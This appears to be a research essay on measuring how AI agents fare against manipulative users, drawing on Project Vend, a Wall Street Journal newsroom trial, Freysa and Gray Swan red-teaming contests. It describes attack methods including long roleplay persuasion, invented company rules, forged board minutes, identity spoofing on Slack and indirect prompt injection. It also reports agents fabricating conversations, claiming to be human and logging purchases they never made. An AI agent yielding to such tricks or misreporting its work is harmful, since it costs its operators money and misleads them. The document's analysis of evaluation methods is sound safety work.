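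Robinson-Cimpian then dropped everyone with three or more rare answers and repeated the analysis. The gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between LGBQ and heterosexual students shrank by more than two-thirds, and the gap between disabled students and others shrank by more than 80 percent. Among students who said they were transgender, the share with frequent suicidal thoughts fell from over 25 percent to under 1 percent. AERA's *Study* (2014), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, reports that including the possible jokers widened the gap in recent cocaine or crack use between LGBQ and heterosexual students from 4 percentage points to 12.

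A few students who answer as a joke can distort a survey's results for a small group because they make up a large share of it. If a survey of 10,000 students includes 300 who have a disability and 200 who falsely claim one, the jokers are 2 percent of the sample but 40 percent of the students who report a disability.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's record on unusual requests. Suppose one ordinary customer in a hundred asks for a refund without a receipt, and every tester does. Even in the invented shop with only 2 testers, the testers would make about two-thirds of these requests, so the agent's record on refunds would mostly reflect how it handles testers. Anthropic has used the word "mischievous" for the staff who goaded its first shopkeeper into selling at a loss.

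Screening for jokers can remove honest students with unusual lives and miss subtler jokers. Later studies disagree about how much the jokers matter. In national data, removing the likeliest ones reduced health gaps between LGBQ and heterosexual students by an average of 46 percent among males and 23 percent among females, though the effect varied by outcome (Medical Xpress, 2018). Researchers who used Add Health, a survey that also questioned parents, classified under 2 percent of the young people as mischievous. They wrote in The Conversation that teenagers attracted to their own sex were no more likely than others to be in that group. Jokers who are spread evenly mostly cancel out when the two groups are compared, but an AI shop usually has no second group.

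Selection may not fully explain the joke answers either. MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014) quotes a young person from Ohio who remembered others joking their way through an anonymous school survey and saying afterwards which answers they had made up, which suggests that at least some of them had an audience in mind.

### What reweighting requires

If selection were the only problem, organisers could correct for it by giving each type of customer the weight it has in the target population. In the hypothetical shop with 40 testers, they would count each tester as 2/40 = 0.05 of a customer and each ordinary customer as 98/60 = 1.63. The loss of $1,080 would then become a profit of $136.

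This works only if the organisers have measured every characteristic that affects the outcome and differs between their customers and the target population. Age and occupation would be easy to ask about, but a liking for puzzles or a grudge against automation would be harder. Degtiar and Rose explain that researchers comparing two treatments need only measure the characteristics that change the difference between them. That isn't enough for someone who wants to estimate a shop's profit, who must meet the full condition.

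Weighting requires every type of person in the target population to be present in the sample. If no thieves visited the office shop, weighting cannot be used to estimate what they would have cost it. According to *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), researchers can then either use a statistical model to extrapolate to the missing people or restrict their conclusions to the kinds of people they observed. The second option would limit Project Vend's conclusions to shops for the staff of AI companies.

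Degtiar and Rose also require that taking part in the study does not itself change the outcome and that people do not affect each other's outcomes. Awareness of the experiment breaks the first condition. If an engineer tries discount codes at work but pays the marked price at the corner shop, the organisers will misjudge her whichever customer type they assign her. Classifying customers by how they behaved in the trial makes this worse, because it treats people whom the trial turned into testers as if they had always been testers. Customer types should be based on facts settled before the trial began, such as a customer's job.

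The organisers also need to know the make-up of the target population. *Weight a Minute* (2025) reports simulations, based on real data, in which weighting a study towards an unrepresentative population gave different estimates from those for the population of interest. Nobody yet knows what share of customers would try to cheat an AI-run shop once such shops were common. The 2 percent above is invented, and if the true figure were 10 percent, the same reweighting would give a loss of $120 instead of a profit of $136.

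### When one success changes the shop for everyone

A weighted average treats each customer's effect on profit as separate. That is reasonable when a tester persuades the agent to give away one can of drink. It fails when a tester changes the shop's rules, as when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* got Claudius to set all its prices to zero, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. From then on, even customers who would have paid get the goods free, so an ordinary customer is no longer worth a fixed $2. If the tester is the tenth of 100 customers, 90 people shop at the new prices, but if the tester is the ninetieth, only 10 do.

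In such a case, the important number is the chance that at least one person succeeds. If each of n people independently has a chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each customer independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk of at least one disaster is about 5 percent with 5 customers and about 50 percent with 70. A trial in a large newsroom could therefore end in disaster while one in a small office went smoothly, even if the agent were the same and the people equally mischievous.

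The formula assumes that every customer has the same chance of getting the agent to give in. If the customers in one shop differ but their average chance is still 1 percent, the risk to the shop is higher. In the extreme case, 69 of the 70 customers have no chance and one expert has a 70 percent chance, so the risk is 70 percent instead of 50. Differences between agents, however, lower the average risk across shops. Suppose half of all agents never give in and the other half have a 2 percent chance of giving in to each customer. The average chance per customer is still 1 percent, but after 70 customers only about 38 percent of the shops will have had a disaster.

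Repeated attacks on language models succeed less often than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance. A security firm tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. With equal, independent chances, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent. When problems differ in difficulty, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates the chance of success for each one separately and then averages the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that when models repeatedly attempt a set of problems, the average success rate rises slowly because some problems are so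 hard that they remain unsolved after very many tries. The problems an attacker faces presumably vary in the same way.

Attempts are not independent either, because testers learn from one another. A discount trick can spread through a chat channel as easily as the tungsten cube orders did at Anthropic. Suppose the first customer has a 1 percent chance of success, and each later customer learns enough from the previous failure to add one percentage point. The chance that at least one customer has succeeded then reaches 50 percent after about 11 customers, compared with about 70 without any learning. Tricks can also spread between shops. After a public contest with over 400 participants, researchers found families of attacks that often worked against several models and in several settings, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the US government's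 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Copying can also lower the risk, if everyone repeats a trick that doesn't work. In both cases, customers of the same shop get similar results, so some shops lose almost nothing and others almost everything. Seventy customers who read the same channel therefore provide much less information than seventy strangers would, and an estimate from a single shop is far less certain than you would expect from its number of customers.

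### Which way the biases run

| Measure | Too high if | Too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of giveaways | Testers are more common or more persistent than in the target population | Real criminals stay away |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Testers are unusually skilled or share tricks that work | Many people make half-hearted attempts |
| Profit | People buy because the seller is an AI or an experiment | Testers take goods, or one of them lowers the prices for everyone |

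Manipulability has two rows because a crowd of amateurs can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose ten skilled testers make one attempt each and five succeed. Then 90 amateurs make one attempt each, and two succeed by luck. The number of giveaways rises from five to seven, while the success rate falls from 50 percent to 7 percent.

Company staff and journalists probably inflate the number of giveaways, since they have time, good ideas and permission to try them. But the same trial can miss more serious weaknesses. Staff have little to gain beyond snacks and a good story, and they could lose their jobs if they go too far. A thief could spend weeks on a method and would keep it secret to reuse it. Google's experience with rewards suggests that higher stakes attract more capable people, and a snack shop offers them very little.

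Results can depend heavily on how hard the attackers try. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against agents running on a 2024 Claude model. US and British government testers then designed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Someone who had tried only the standard attacks would have thought the model far safer than it was.

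A long run of failed attacks may not be reassuring either. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which some 6,000 prompt injection attempts had all failed. If these had been independent attempts by typical attackers, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05 percent. Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. More attempts by the same sort of people would not solve this problem, because that type of attacker would still be missing from the sample.

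A trial can overstate or understate profit, and the errors can cancel out. Suppose the invented shop also attracts people who want a souvenir from an AI shopkeeper, and it makes a profit of $10 on each of them. With 58 ordinary customers, 32 souvenir hunters and 10 testers, it makes $116 + $320 − $300 = $136. It would make the same profit from 98 ordinary customers and 2 testers, so the trial's result is right by accident. If the souvenir hunters lose interest and the testers don't, the same agent will lose $184.

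## Company staff and journalists as customers: Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the Project Vend shop in two phases during 2025 and then set up a copy at the *Wall Street Journal*. We know the number of testers in the invented shop above, but Anthropic's two reports don't give the number of customers who were testing Claudius or how often they tried. The reports describe individual incidents in more detail, and it is often fairly clear what sort of customer each one required.

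### The first shop

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Anthropic told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs had built the agent in about three days, mostly by reusing code from its simulated vending business. The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they had expected Claudius to choose snacks, watch what sold and try alternatives. They had not designed the shop for special orders, but staff asked for odd items over Slack anyway. The founders had imagined an entrepreneur that might stock something once five other people had asked for it, but Claudius treated each request as an order.

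Customers cannot argue with a normal vending machine, but Project Vend's customers could message the agent on Slack. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund called the chat channel by far the biggest difference from the simulation, because it let in so many adversarial messages. Some of what happened next therefore depended on Slack as well as on the people using it.

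Staff persuaded Claudius to issue numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Petersson remembers an employee who got free chips by claiming he was poor and had lost his food stamps, although such stories usually failed. Another employee questioned the 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up about 99 percent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

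Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large purchase of tungsten cubes. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and had to sell them for less than it had paid. The loss was partly due to a joke that caught on among the staff, which would be unlikely to happen in the same way at, say, an insurance company. The other cause was Claudius's failure to check costs, which would have lost money in the same way on ordinary products such as printer cartridges.

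One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic counts this as a missed opportunity, which is fair as a test of business sense. But the customer could have ordered the drink for $15, so the offer was probably a joke, a test or a kindness to the shop. Few ordinary customers would have made such an offer, and the $85 profit from accepting it could have made the agent look better than it was.

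Other customers tried to help. One pointed out that Claudius was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free, but Claudius didn't change its plans. Another suggested taking advance orders for special items, and Claudius started a "Custom Concierge" service to do so.

| Event in the first shop | What it took from the customers | Would an ordinary office produce it? |
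|---|---|---|
| Claudius asked for payment to an account it had made up | Only a purchase | Yes |
| It sold Coke Zero next to free Coke Zero | Nothing | Yes, if the employer provides drinks |
| It gave out discount codes and free snacks | People who asked, and kept asking | Probably, but less often |
| It lost money on tungsten cubes | A running joke | Not with cubes, but possibly with other special orders |
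| It ignored $100 for a $15 six-pack | An offer of nearly seven times the usual price | Unlikely |
| It claimed to be a human in a blue blazer | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Possibly |

The last column is a judgement, because there was no second shop in an ordinary office for comparison. The episode in the last row began when Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, its supplier. It replied with annoyance when a real employee corrected it, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person. Backlund links the breakdown to his own brief, informal messages, which Claudius considered unprofessional. Anthropic says it does not know the trigger.

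### New models, new rules and a chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Anthropic considers such procedures among the most effective changes, though they raised prices and lengthened waits.

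Two other agents also joined Claudius. Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After Seymour Cash joined, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, even though the business had expanded to New York, London and a second machine in San Francisco.

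Anthropic doubts that Seymour deserves the credit. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with either one the business loses all the revenue from a sale, while a discount loses only part of it. The fall in discounts therefore overstates how strict the agents had become, though by how much depends on how common refunds were before they tripled.

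Better prompts also made Claudius less inclined to give unwise discounts. Anthropic says it helped that staff "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals", largely because they had moved on to other tricks. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below market value.

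The vote on a name for the new chief executive went even worse. One employee said Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had told him that all 164,000 Apple employees supported his suggestion, so Claudius added 164,000 votes. Another convinced Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius mistook the vote on the name for a vote on the job and announced that the colleague had won. The organisers had to step in to give the job back to Seymour.

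A count of discounts would not include any of these incidents. If the same people stop asking for 20 percent off and start proposing illegal contracts, the count falls, even though the agent may still be just as easy to manipulate.

### Why the improvement has no clear owner

The number of discounts is the number of requests multiplied by the share that the agent grants. Suppose staff made 100 requests a month in the first phase and Claudius granted half of them. A fall of 80 percent would leave 10 discounts, which could come about in several ways:

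| Invented example | Requests | Share granted | Discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Stricter agent, same customers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Same agent, tired customers | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Some of both | 40 | 25% | 10 |

Anthropic reports the change in the last column but not in the other two. Seymour's approvals can't show those changes, because they cover only the requests that Claudius referred to Seymour, not those it refused itself. Someone could count the customers' requests in the Slack messages, but that would not fully separate the agent's contribution from the customers'. People who keep hearing "no" eventually stop asking, so a stricter agent would itself cause some of the tiredness. Staff may also have lost interest for reasons unrelated to Claudius's answers. Anthropic notes that an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem surprisingly normal.

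A stricter agent might also encourage some customers to try harder to trick it. Andon Labs later put a machine in the offices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where it runs on xAI's model Grok. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok was harder to trick than Claude, and that this might be why people there tried more sophisticated attacks. This was only his impression, without figures to support it. If he is right, strictness drives away people who ask casually and attracts those who enjoy a challenge. The share of requests granted could then rise even while the agent was getting better.

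Comparing the offices might have helped tell the two explanations apart. Staff in San Francisco had been bargaining with Claudius for months by the time the shops opened in New York and London. If discounts had fallen in San Francisco but stayed high in the new shops, tired customers would have been the better explanation. Anthropic's chart of weekly profits combines all the locations, so it doesn't allow this comparison. The test would have been imperfect anyway, since the new customers had asked for a shop because they felt left out, and had presumably heard which tricks worked.

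Some of the progress seems to come from changes to the agents. The first Claudius lost money on metal cubes because it didn't check what they cost, while the second was given purchase prices and told to look things up. Gentler customers would not have prevented those losses. Anthropic says Claudius became much better at good-faith business, such as finding suppliers and setting sensible prices, but was still an easy target for the more adversarial staff.

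Even the good-faith sales were unusual. The most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo. Clothius made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them itself. The shop sold branded goods to the staff of a fast-growing company and had a supplier willing to buy equipment for it, advantages that a snack machine at a railway station lacks.

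### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

Anthropic noticed that its employees were attacking Claudius less often and suspected that the novelty was wearing off. To find new attackers, it offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tried the set-ups from both phases over three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, wrote the account that *To Vima* republished.

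At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and the older version of Claudius stuck to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it dated from 1962 and served snacks in the basement of a Soviet university in Moscow. After more than 140 messages, it accepted the role and declared a free-for-all, meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and that it had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

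Long's persistence may have contributed more to the collapse than the number of people involved, although a larger group is more likely to include someone who succeeds. Backlund has said that Claude usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. Hardly any ordinary customer would send 140 messages to save a few dollars on snacks. A reporter might do so for fun or for an article, and a criminal might if there were something more valuable to steal.

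After a week, Andon Labs and Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it turned down price cuts and special requests. Then Long came back with a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose, and that its purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, in which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed this with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

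The newsroom trial partly tested whether the improvements from the second phase would hold up against new adversaries. The newer set-up had mostly profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices, but much the same set-up gave everything away within two weeks in the newsroom. The profitable weeks are therefore poor evidence that the agents could resist a determined customer. The newsroom result does not show how much of the 80 percent fall in discounts was due to staff growing tired, because the customers' freshness was not the only difference.

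Anthropic had invited the journalists to stress-test the shop. Its own employees also liked to provoke Claudius, but many of them presumably also wanted snacks, and the shop was in their office for months. The journalists had the shop for three weeks, and one of them was writing an article about it.

The newsroom machine relied on an honour system. It had no sensors or locks, only a touch screen and a security camera that Stern had attached, and she recorded the stock by hand. Goods taken without payment would have added to the losses regardless of Claudius's prices. But Anthropic's first shop was an open refrigerator with an iPad for payment, so in this respect the newsroom machine differed more from an ordinary vending machine than from the shop in Anthropic's office.

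Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. A company that built a shopkeeper on a public version might have had less trouble. It isn't clear that this made the newsroom different from Anthropic's own shops, where Anthropic had not added new defences for the second phase either.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. As messages accumulate, a model can stop following its original instructions. This is a weakness of the agent, but the customers helped to fill the window. Dozens of journalists arguing with a shopkeeper write far more text than the same number of people ordering a drink, and in most of it they urge the agent to do something it shouldn't.

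The journalists also had a week to practise on the older version before they tried the newer one. Long knew by then that an elaborate story could work, and she prepared documents for the second attempt. The newer version therefore faced more skilled opponents, and they needed forged corporate records to defeat it, whereas Barry had got the older version to set all its prices to zero by citing a rule that didn't exist. The newer version may well have been harder to fool, but one collapse of each, with the same reporter closely involved in both, is too little evidence to say how much harder.

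### A disaster or a successful test

Stern and Graham disagreed about what the trial was for. Stern considered it a "complete disaster", while Graham regarded everything that broke as something to fix and praised the journalists as the most eloquent red-teamers he had ever seen.

The trial does not show that Stern's verdict applies to AI shopkeepers in general, because its customers were journalists competing to outwit the shopkeeper, unlike those of a normal shop. A narrower version of her criticism still holds, because the journalists were useful stand-ins for criminals. An agent that lets anyone with a forged PDF take control of the business is unsafe if it will ever meet a fraudster, and fraudsters forge documents to gain far more than a games console.

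Graham's reading assumes that the purpose was to find weaknesses. If so, $1,000 is a modest price, and a test in which the newsroom only bought snacks would have been a waste of time. His reading also assumes that fixing what broke will make the agent safer in general, not just block the last trick. Anthropic's experience with its own staff gives some reason to doubt this, because the employees trying to trick the agent moved on to contracts and elections when discounts no longer interested them.

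Graham also told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. Red-teaming alone cannot support that claim, because measuring progress would require the same attackers to make a similar effort against the old agent and the new one. The newsroom came closer to this than Anthropic's offices did, since its reporters tried both versions of the agent. Both versions ended up giving everything away.

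Anthropic treats the profits from its own staff as a sign that the agents had become better at business, and the losses at the newspaper as the result of red-teaming. Both explanations may be correct, but the office customers were also testers, and they had grown tired of testing. Anyone who discounts the newsroom's losses because the customers were testers should therefore discount the office profits too.

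### Other offices

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several AI companies and companies close to the industry, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people at every site tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day. The company welcomed this as crowdsourced safety testing. It acknowledged that the arrangement might sacrifice some realism but thought the trade-off was right for the time being. It said it might look for less hostile places if models improved and became aware of their unusual situation. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

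One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It accepted a customer's order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold store credit worth $50 for $1. Another customer ordered $50,000 of this credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay with the credit he was buying. The agent calculated that it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 and had taken in $40.

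The agent cancelled the orders for the Happy Hour after a question about whether the shop could afford it. Before cancelling, it wrote to Andon Labs for advice, noting that a customer it trusted had warned it about its finances. Andon Labs reports that such reminders, from its own staff or from well-meaning customers, effectively counter the constant exploitative requests. Customers at an AI company may therefore both cause a crisis and help to end it. Ordinary customers would be less likely to request something like a car, but they might also be less likely to warn the agent that it was running out of money.

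In another case, people created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No sale went through, because a human had to approve purchases. The trick exploited a flaw in the software, which showed the agent only users' names. Thieves would also have had good reason to try this, and would probably have been less obvious about it.

The founders disagree about how realistic these offices are. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that they were probably less realistic than the simulation, because AI researchers treat the agent as a company mascot to play with. Backlund wasn't sure, because he expects people to mess with an AI agent wherever they can chat with it. Petersson accepted this, but replied that a machine would be closer to the simulation if its customers didn't know about the AI. The two views are compatible, since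 the founders were describing different kinds of machine.

Petersson told Latent Space that a machine in a public place would probably not have worked, because people would have vandalised it. Anthropic's office avoided that problem, but the customers there were unusually good at manipulating language models.

The machines have since spread to other AI companies. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that OpenAI and xAI have them, and the founders say that most AI labs now do. Petersson found the conversations at xAI fairly similar to those at Anthropic, with many attempts to trick the agent. He thought customers adapted to the agent's manner, so Claude's more emotional style encouraged people to treat it as a pet. The founders also report that with newer models Claudius is less prone to quoting prices that are too low, so it needs a strict chief executive less.

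Petersson says the first machine was doing so well six months after it opened at Anthropic that it had become "a bit boring". This could mean the agent had stopped making amusing mistakes, or that people had stopped provoking such mistakes. The timing fits Anthropic's account, in which both happened at once.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune an agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. The staff immediately tried to break it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Vendo refused to buy firearms, edible insects or marijuana. One editor had Claude write a letter on the conference hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too.

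This may be progress, since forged documents had brought down the shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, but the attacks differed as well as the agents. Long built up her story over many messages, and she wanted a snack shop to stop charging, which is unwise but legal. The accounts of the Fortune test describe a single letter, and many of the requests there were for goods that a cautious model would refuse to sell to anyone. Even the first Claudius, which gave discounts freely, had refused orders for sensitive items.

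Vendo had more trouble with the volume of work. With dozens of requests to handle at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Some of the load came from people trying to break it, but handling requests from 25 colleagues before the same deadline is an ordinary problem for a conference organiser.

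## Prize hunters and invited attackers

The published accounts of the office shops don't show how many customers were testing the agent. Contests and red-teaming studies avoid this problem because nearly everyone who takes part is trying to break the agent. For the weighted average above, they measure how an agent fares with adversarial testers, but not how many testers it would meet in an ordinary deployment. They also offer money or an explicit invitation, which affects who takes part and how hard they try.

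### Freysa

Freysa, an agent instructed never to give away its pot of cryptocurrency, went online on 22 November 2024. Whoever persuaded it to hand over the money could keep the whole pot. According to Bitcoinist's *Only in crypto user outsmarts AI ethereum bonanza*, a message cost about $10 at first, and the price rose exponentially towards a ceiling of $4,500. Seventy percent of each fee went into the pot, and the developers kept the rest.

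Within a week, a player known as p0pular.eth had won. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the prize was $47,316.05, that 195 players had made 482 attempts, and that a message cost $449.22 by the end. Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* quotes the agent's announcement on X, which gives the same numbers of players and attempts.

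The blog post *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000* reports that some players just sent greetings while messages were cheap, and that players became more inventive as the fee rose. If the fee rose by a constant percentage, it went up about 0.8 percent per message, and half of the 482 messages cost less than about $67. Many of the failed attempts therefore came from people who had risked little. By the end, the prize was about 105 times the fee, so another message made financial sense only if it had a better than 1 in 105 chance of working. People who paid for worse odds were playing for fun or fame, or overestimated their chances.

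The fee also discouraged slow persuasion. Katherine Long, the reporter who wore Claudius down with more than 140 messages, paid nothing to send them. At Freysa's final price, 140 messages would have cost about $63,000, more than the prize, so the contest favoured players who could prepare one very good message.

One success in 482 attempts is a rate of 0.2 percent, but that rate is weak evidence of how hard the agent was to manipulate, because the game ended with the first success. Even if every message had the same independent chance of working, a first success at the 482nd attempt would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130 (a 95 percent confidence interval). The messages didn't have equal chances, since some were only greetings.

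### Public red-teaming competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs larger contests in which people compete for prizes by attacking many agents at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked 22 language models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. One agent sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and attackers had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Another was a medical clerk that had to keep patients from seeing one another's records.

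*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week successor with 13 newer models and 41 scenarios. Attackers could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as an e-mail, a file or a web page, and could not talk to the agent themselves. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it.

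| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt | Agents broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, 2024 | $47,316 | 195 | 482 | 1 | 0.2% | 1 of 1 |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 62,000 | 3.5% | 22 of 22 |
| Gray Swan, results published in 2026 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 of 13 |

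Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the contest among the outside safety checks on the company's new model. Companies thus now use such contests as part of the evidence about their models, so it matters which number from a contest they quote.

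### Success per attempt and broken at least once

The last two columns of the table measure different things, although the term "attack success rate" can refer to either. Gray Swan (2025) used it for successes divided by chats, which ranged from 1.47 to 6.49 percent across the 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that success rates are close to 100 percent, meaning the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeds against an agent when researchers try many that have already worked somewhere.

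Success per attempt measures how often a single try by someone from this crowd works. A snack shop owner needs that rate and the expected number of tries to estimate how many cans of drink the shop will lose. Whether anyone in the crowd broke the agent at least once matters more when a single success is ruinous or easy to copy. Freysa, for example, lost all the money even though it resisted more than 99 percent of attempts.

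Success per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attacks, so the success rate was 3.2 percent of all tries but 12.8 percent of submissions. The rate can vary even more in a shop. Long's success rate with Claudius was 100 percent if her 140 messages count as one attempt, but less than 1 percent if each message counts separately.

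Whether an agent breaks at least once depends on how many people attack it and for how long. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, succeeded in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts, a model ten times as robust would still have had a more than 99 percent chance of being broken at least once. In a contest this large, knowing that attackers broke every model doesn't help readers tell a fairly good model from an excellent one.

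The share of tasks on which a model failed is more informative. In the main part of the contest, attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 tasks, but Opus 4.5 on only 13 (35 percent). If Opus had been equally weak on every task and the attempts had been evenly spread, attackers would have broken it on about 80 percent of tasks. Either its weaknesses or the attackers' attempts were concentrated on certain tasks.

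### What the contests can compare

The contest was better designed for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would fail in use. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order for each participant, so that people wouldn't all concentrate on a famous model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers from the same pool. A large gap between two models, such as 0.5 against 8.5 percent, is therefore probably due to the models.

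Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates themselves as measures of security in real deployments. The attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real outsiders would have to find this out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That is too strong, because the bound holds only for attackers with similar skill and effort. In the CAISI tests above, tailored attacks did far better than standard ones, so more skilled or persistent attackers could exceed these rates.

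The fall from 3.5 to 3.2 percent between the two contests also doesn't show progress, because the rules differed. In 2025 participants could talk to many of the agents directly, as customers talk to a shopkeeper, but in the later contest they could only plant text. Planted text worked far more often than conversation in 2025, with average success rates of 27.1 and 5.7 percent (the paper calculates these on a different basis from the rates in the table). The later contest also required attackers to conceal what they had done. An agent could have become much harder to fool in conversation without changing the 3.2 percent.

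The attackers changed too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because doing so takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. The top performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking models. If better agents drive away the amateurs, those who remain will be more skilled on average, so the attackers' success rate can stay level even as the agents improve.

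### What the prizes reward

The ten leading participants in 2025 made up about half a percent of the field but scored 8,955 breaks, about 14 percent of the total. The top five each scored 924, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that they had run out of targets, so their scores may understate what they could do.

Scoring rules affect what participants look for. Gray Swan gave prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a particular model on a particular task, so a participant who found an attack that worked had good reason to try it everywhere. In its contest, Microsoft awarded bonus points for solving levels that few other teams solved (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge*, 2025), which gave teams a reason to skip easy targets. The same participants could produce quite different success rates under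 the two sets of rules.

Many successes may therefore come from a few ideas. In the later Gray Swan contest, one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the same problem with automated attack tools. Researchers used two such tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, then retrained the model separately on each collection. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. Yet new attacks succeeded on as many as 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think that much of the larger collection consisted of the same few tricks in different words. The test was small, but it is a good reason not to count each of the 62,000 successes as a separate weakness.

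### *Agents of Chaos* and the single counterexample

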